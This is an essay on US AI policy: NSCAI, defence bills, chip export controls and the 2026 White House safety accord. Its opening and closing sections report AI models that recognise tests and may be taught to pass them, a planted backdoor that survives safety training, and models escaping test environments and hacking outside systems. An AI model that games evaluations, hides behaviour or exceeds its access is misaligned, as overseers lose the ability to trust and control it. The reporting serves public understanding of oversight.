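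Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If the models were safe mostly because their capabilities were limited, they will become less safe as they improve. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

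METR had much fuller access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from models doing AI research was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. CNAS considers misalignment especially dangerous in AI research, because a faulty model that helps train or test its successor could pass on the fault.

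Newer models behave better in tests, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. XenoSpectrum lists two possible explanations, better training and greater awareness of being tested. The reports that accompanied OpenAI's and Anthropic's November 2026 models don't settle the question, because those models mostly behaved as well as or better than earlier ones but also showed more suspicion that they were being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may simply have taught their models to do well on the published alignment tests.

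### AI as a normal technology

Many experts think this worry misplaces the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion on AI into three camps. One regards AI as largely a mirage, and another expects systems that act with growing independence and may escape control. The middle camp takes its name from "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to treating AI as "a separate species".

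In this view, AI may matter as much as electricity did, but it will also take decades to spread, while factories and offices reorganize around it. People and institutions remain the actors, and a model has only the access they give it. An organization that catches a tool cheating on small jobs has good reason to keep it away from large ones. The real dangers are brittle products, people who trust them too much, and cheap tools that more attackers can use. The missile strike on the school in Minab fits this account better than Bostrom's, because hurried officials and an outdated record caused most of the harm.

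The sceptics can also explain the incidents of 2026. People connected the models to the internet and removed the safeguards, then found the problem and changed the procedure, which is how other industries have learned from accidents. The British institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

The best reply disputes the claim that organizations will filter out bad systems before trusting them. Such filtering depends on faults appearing in small jobs, and a model that recognizes a test may not show them. CNAS reports that Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger, and that the models passed standard safety evaluations. Further safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows that such a fault can survive testing, but not that ordinary training produces one.

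Organizations may also decide not to wait for proof that a system is safe. CNAS quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A commander who accepts that judgment will connect a useful system to more data and more weapons before anyone has shown that doing so is safe.

A narrower dispute is whether safety is a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that it is not, and the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes is. Both are right about some cases. The same polite email can be fraud or customer service depending on who sends it, so the model that writes it can't be called safe or unsafe on its own. But a model that fakes its results will do so in a hospital and in a headquarters, and only its developer can retrain it.

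### From one clause to a Senate hearing

The argument about objectives had reached an official American body by October 2023. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), from a committee that advises the President, notes that a system may optimize for a known objective and still cause unintended harm. In March 2024, a report commissioned by the US government went much further and fully securitized AI. It warned of an "extinction-level threat to the human species", according to a TIME article republished by OODA Loop. Its three authors had spoken to more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees. They compared advanced AI to the arrival of nuclear weapons and wanted Congress to outlaw training above a set level of computing power.

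Washington's think tanks have taken up the subject more calmly. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research, including two members of Congress, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, published in January 2026, records participants' concern that a system with a misaligned objective might fail through "sustained patterns of behavior" that are hard to detect or interrupt. Two months later, CNAS, which in 2019 had assured readers that they need not fear a robot uprising, published *Off Target*, a paper devoted to misalignment. It recommends that defence agencies treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability and run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators. Project Maven's Jack Shanahan commented on drafts.

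Not everyone made the distinction. In the same month, New Lines Institute (2026) argued that even the most capable models were too unreliable to use unsupervised where failures would hurt people, because their benchmark scores had risen faster than their reliability. NSCAI's chapter 7 had raised the same concern five years earlier, and it still applies to many products.

By May, the Federation of American Scientists was trying to fit misalignment into a formula security officials already use, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. "Threat" normally means a hostile actor with intentions and capabilities. The federation suggested that poor oversight of a powerful system, which would normally count as a vulnerability, could turn the system itself into a threat.

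Some of this writing exists because philanthropists already worried about the problem paid for it. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the 2020 joint comment, funded both of the federation's reports. Coefficient Giving, a longtime funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the CNAS paper. These interests deserve the same scrutiny as the commercial interests of NSCAI's members, though the incidents of 2026 did not depend on any grant.

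On 30 September 2026, six years after the joint comment, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the Hugging Face hack and similar cases before a Senate subcommittee on homeland security (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The senators had titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", identifying an attacker in the alignment problem, which had lacked one in 2020.

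## From framing to law, budgets and export controls

The senators at that hearing had few existing laws to draw on. Washington had written most of its AI policy since 2018 with China in mind, and had passed much of it through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the bill as one of the few that Congress must pass every year. That makes it useful for passing proposals that would never get a vote of their own.

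This helps explain why the race framing produced more law than the others. A plan for staying ahead of China is much easier to put in a defence bill than Henry Kissinger's fear of what AI would do to human reason. Kissinger had asked for a commission of thinkers, but Congress created NSCAI, a commission on security and competition. It worked much like a congressional drafting office, sending proposals every few months, some with bill text.

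### Maven, the Joint AI Center and five principles

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 without waiting for a commission, and in June 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI through the armed forces. Jack Shanahan moved from Maven to run JAIC. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the centre into a new office under a chief digital and AI officer.

In February 2020, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles that Eric Schmidt's Defense Innovation Board had drafted. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The fifth comes closest to the alignment problem. Under it, engineers should build systems to fulfil their intended functions, and people must be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

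On paper, the principle covers a system with the wrong objective as well as one that fails in the snow. But an off switch helps only if somebody notices the fault, and the principle includes no method for finding behaviour that appears only outside tests.

### From a report to section 1531

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contained 66 recommendations and an appendix of bill text. The commission reported in instalments, which got some of its advice into law before it finished its work. Early in 2020, for example, it advised that JAIC's director should report to the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 put the centre directly under the secretary.

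Another proposal took longer and changed more on the way:

- **October 2020.** The interim report calls for a "digital ecosystem" for national-security AI, in which researchers could share data, trained models, software tools, test sites and computing power over a network. It leaves the details to the final report.
- **March 2021.** The final report says the foundations for using AI across the Pentagon must be in place by 2025. Draft legislation comes with it.
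- **Later in 2021.** Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik offer 11 amendments to the defence bill that carry out NSCAI recommendations. A House committee adopts them by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.
- **27 December 2021.** President Biden signs the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. Section 1531 tells the Pentagon to plan a modern computing infrastructure for developing and testing AI.

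According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, the section required a working group with members from at least ten Pentagon offices and a report to Congress within 180 days. Congress ordered only a plan for the infrastructure the commission had requested, which was inexpensive and therefore easy to add to a 2,165-page bill.

Langevin and Stefanik had also led the effort to create NSCAI, and they ran the House subcommittee that handled its subject. Congress had asked for the commission's advice and picked the people who gave it, and that advice came through the members who had wanted it. This was an efficient way to make law, but it gave nobody much reason to ask whether the commission was working on the right problem.

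### How many recommendations became law

How many of the commission's recommendations were carried out depends on what counts as a recommendation and what counts as carrying it out. With Honor's *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* counts 45 recommendations in the final report, far fewer than the interim report alone contained. With Honor, which supports veterans in Congress, lobbied for some of the provisions.

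By one rough estimate, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about 20% of the commission's recommendations by December 2024. The estimate comes without a list of those recommendations, so it is hard to check. If all 11 of the Langevin and Stefanik amendments had become law, and each had matched one of With Honor's 45 recommendations, they alone would have covered 24% of that list. The estimate is probably based on a longer list or excludes half-measures such as section 1531.

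Even so, 20% would not be unusually low. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national-security commissions. Those that did not follow a crisis generally got about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). The most successful, which the executive branch created in response to a crisis, got about half.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress also created without a crisis, did much better. With Honor counts 78 of the commission's 116 recommendations (67%) as "implemented or nearly implemented", so the share fully implemented is lower.

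The defence part of NSCAI's record should be the easiest to check. Section 247 of the 2022 act required the Pentagon to tell Congress whether it would carry out each recommendation, and to give either a plan for doing so or a reason for refusing.

### Money for research and factories

The 2021 defence act, which also contained the National AI Initiative Act, became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. Eleven days later the White House opened a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate federal work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine used the race framing even in a client notice about the new offices, *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021), which said the act had given the United States a substantial boost in the "race for global AI leadership".

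The part of the act least related to the AI race may have mattered most for safety. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published it in January 2023, and it gave companies and agencies a common vocabulary for those risks.

Congress did not adopt NSCAI's $32 billion plan for civilian research. Military budgets grew more. The commission had wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that figure includes buying drones and vessels, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

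Most of the new civilian money went to chip factories. Congress had authorised subsidies for them in the 2021 defence act but had not funded them. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for manufacturing. It also gave companies a 25% tax credit for investing in chip plants. NSCAI had asked for 40%, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025.

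The act totaled roughly $280 billion, most of it for scientific research that later Congresses would still have to fund. With Honor describes the whole amount as an investment in chip manufacturing.

NSCAI deserves only part of the credit for the subsidies. Chip companies lobbied hard for them, and a chip shortage during the pandemic had closed car plants in several states, so members of Congress had reasons unrelated to AI to vote for new factories. The race framing did help justify giving public money to profitable companies. In August 2025, the Trump administration went further and converted some of Intel's subsidies into a government stake of about 10% in the company.

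### How the chip controls work

NSCAI's *The Final Report* recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chipmaking. Each generation of the manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same space, and a new one arrives roughly every two years. If each generation of chips did 1.5 times as much work for the same electricity, a country two generations behind would need 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the electricity to train the same model, as well as more chips.

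In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the target of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough and the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private body that had succeeded NSCAI.

The Commerce Department published the new rules three weeks later, on 7 October. They worked in four ways:

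- **Chips.** Companies need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China.
- **Tools.** They need one to supply equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. For processors, the line is roughly the 14-nanometre generation, which the leading manufacturers had reached by about 2015.
- **People.** Americans may not help those factories without a licence.
- **Foreign production.** The rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Without this, they would have missed Nvidia's best chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

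The commission had concentrated on manufacturing equipment, so restricting finished chips went beyond its advice.

The rule for chips relied on a score. If a chip performs *T* trillion operations a second on numbers that are *b* bits long, its score is

$$P = T \times b$$

A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives it a score of 4,992. It could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

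Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the test for link speed and added lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

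| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia obeyed the law each time. Companies can design products to stay within any numerical limit, so officials have to keep changing it.

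### The controls loosen

The Biden administration kept tightening export controls. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machinery, to adopt their own restrictions, and in December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. In its last week in office, it issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

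In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged for the government to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly to get them to use Chinese ones.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with a score of about 15,800, in return for 25% of the revenue. He excluded Nvidia's two newer product lines, Blackwell and Rubin. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing officials to consider licence applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000.

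That decision resembles the two-generation policy that Sullivan had rejected, since the H200 belongs to the product line before Blackwell. But NSCAI was concerned with what China could manufacture, not what it could buy. Letting China buy older American chips speeds up Chinese AI in the short run, even if it slows the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

### What the controls achieved

The United States and its allies met the target by NSCAI's measure. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, reached roughly the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 and has struggled to move much beyond it because it can't buy the machines that make finer patterns practical. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in late 2025. The 5- and 3-nanometre generations fall in between, so the lead is about three generations, or somewhat less counting SMIC's latest improvements.

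Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. A large lead in chips has so far produced a small lead in AI, contrary to what the commission's reasoning implied.

DeepSeek's history suggests some reasons. The company trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The year-long gap between the two versions therefore mattered, as did DeepSeek's skill at getting more out of each chip.

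Smuggling helped Chinese companies too, though its scale is poorly known. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

There is also good evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and comparing the best models doesn't measure either.

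Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure that encouraged Chinese competitors. His company lost sales because of them, so his verdict should be treated with caution, but the controls do give Chinese buyers who can't rely on American chips more reason to buy domestic ones, even if those are worse. The controls may therefore have slowed China at first but made it a stronger rival later. Four years is too short to tell.

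### Who wrote the advice and who paid for it

The commissioners' companies stood to gain from several of these policies. For example, one section of the 2022 defence act required JAIC to make it easier for the Pentagon to contract with leading AI companies. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had helped shape AI legislation without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. CNBC did not find that he had broken any rules, and Congress had wanted people from industry on the commission. Disclosure would still have helped readers of the commission's reports judge its advice on spending.

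The commission was not open at first, either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued it in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. A federal court ruled in December 2019 that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings. The public plenary sessions that its staff later cited as evidence of openness came after the second ruling.

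Georgetown's CSET had a different kind of backer. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started it with a $55 million grant. Open Philanthropy cared about catastrophic risks from AI and wanted policymakers to have better technical advice. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had no chip factory that stood to receive subsidies, though he later invested in Anthropic.

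CSET influenced policy through people as much as papers. Jason Matheny, its first director, and Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan, who had written its studies of chips and computing power, all took White House jobs on technology under Biden. Donors worried about AI catastrophes had thus helped to prepare a policy that officials justified mainly by military competition with China. The two concerns overlap, since a government that can track advanced chips can more easily track who is training dangerous models. But export controls alone place no duties on American laboratories.

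NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, which his family's foundation supports. NSCAI's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became the new project's chief executive, much of the staff followed him, and Robert Work joined its board. Schmidt modelled it on a 1950s Rockefeller project that Kissinger had directed. The new body could continue the commission's work indefinitely, and courts could not require it to open its meetings.

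Kissinger, who had earlier wanted philosophers on a commission, joined the advisory board of With Honor Action, the group that lobbied for NSCAI's provisions as amendments to the defence bill. He praised the group for helping to modernize national security for the opportunities of AI.

### Suchman's objection

In 2021 AI Now, a New York research institute critical of the technology industry, published the most thorough attack on the commission's starting point. In it, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University argued that the commission had not examined its main premises. She said it treated AI as one coherent and powerful thing, assumed that security meant American military and economic dominance, and then presented faster adoption as a necessity when it was a choice.

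AI Now also objected to NSCAI's plan for a national pool of computing power for researchers. The institute expected the government to rent much of that power from the big cloud companies, so a plan meant to reduce their dominance could increase it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing, had people on the commission.

The commission defended its work by arguing that a democracy that declined to compete would leave AI standards to governments that cared less about privacy and civil rights. Schmidt and Work wrote in October 2020 of a "fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy", and said that standards for AI should reflect American values. In the final report's chapter on privacy and civil rights, NSCAI argues that the United States must set an example for countries tempted by techno-authoritarian government.

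That is a fair answer to anyone who says the commission ignored civil liberties. It doesn't answer Suchman, because the contest between systems is one of the premises she wanted the commission to examine. She is right that "AI" covers many technologies, but since 2022 one of them, the LLM, has become so general that treating AI as a single important thing makes more sense than it did when she wrote.

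### What the agenda left out

NSCAI wanted the government to test the systems it bought. It did not propose that anyone test a company's most capable models before release, or supervise the laboratories that build them. Both ideas entered federal policy within about two and a half years of the final report, but neither has been firmly established since.

| Measure | When it arrived | What happened next |
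|---|---|---|
| Companies promise outside testing before release | July 2023, by seven companies at the White House | Voluntary |
| Developers must report large training runs and safety tests to the government | October 2023, by executive order | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| A federal institute gets access to models before release | August 2024, by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic | The institute lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025 |
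| Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | September 2025, by California law | In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| Federal review of frontier models | June 2026, by executive order | Voluntary and confidential |

Congress passed none of these measures, but it has been more willing to legislate on AI at the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, many of which aim to speed up adoption. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to work out how the department should evaluate and govern the most advanced systems, including AGI.

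The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the order behind the June 2026 review in familiar terms, as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Officials who would probably not have accepted a review labelled as AI safety got one as part of a policy on cybersecurity and American leadership.

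It was hard to know what the review involved. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test for biological weapons could help people trying to build them, and a published test of behaviour can end up in a model's training data. Those reasons don't apply to the rules about who gets access and what happens when a model fails.

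### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The race framing reached its strongest form in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to watch the two countries' relations, made 32 recommendations that year. At the top was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk explains the two mechanisms it proposed:

- The Pentagon would give AI projects a "DX rating", its highest priority. A supplier must fill a DX order before any other, so an AI project could go to the front of the queue for scarce parts.
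- Congress would let the executive branch sign large contracts, lasting several years, with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

Neither mechanism requires anyone to show that the resulting system could be controlled. The commission proposed to buy AGI much as the Pentagon buys submarines, even though it expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also odd. The government owned that project, kept it secret and was its only customer, while in 2024 private companies owned the leading AI systems and sold them to the public. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

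The history of the atomic bomb is also a warning. American scientists built the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, and learned near the end of the war that the German programme had never come close. They carried on, and tested their first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. The commission had better evidence in one respect, because China does have strong AI companies. But it needed to show that China was racing for AGI in particular, and China's capable chatbots and its plans to use AI in factories don't establish that.

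No government crash programme followed in the next year. Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission repeated the comparison with the Manhattan Project but set a different goal, using AI to speed up scientific research. Meanwhile, the companies competed with their own money.

The administration continued to describe AI as a race. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and made 103 recommendations for winning it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, which brought the companies closer to the military without a Manhattan Project.

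### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with the companies' own models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it expects from companies that train frontier models:

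1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from the teams and auditors and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The first layer is a real change. NSCAI's list of ways AI can fail did not include pursuing the wrong objective. Five years later, a president signed a document that asks companies to monitor alignment. The incidents of 2026 explain this change better than any think tank's paper does. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments.

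The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

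News from the same day showed why an internal team may not be enough. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and an independent board committee might have taken them more seriously, but only if someone had passed the warnings on.

The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers of open-weight models did not sign. The terms are so light that they are unlikely to slow American companies much, though a supporter of the race framing could complain that they slow only Americans.

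A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House still sees AI as a security matter first. The Federal Trade Commission has some relevant experience because it polices companies that deceive their customers.

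The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Under the terms reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

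Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. But financial auditors work to accounting standards that somebody else wrote, and a regulator can punish them for approving false figures. At first, the AI auditors will have neither outside standards nor a regulator with that power. They could start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards, and, as Stan points out, they have no deadline for finishing.
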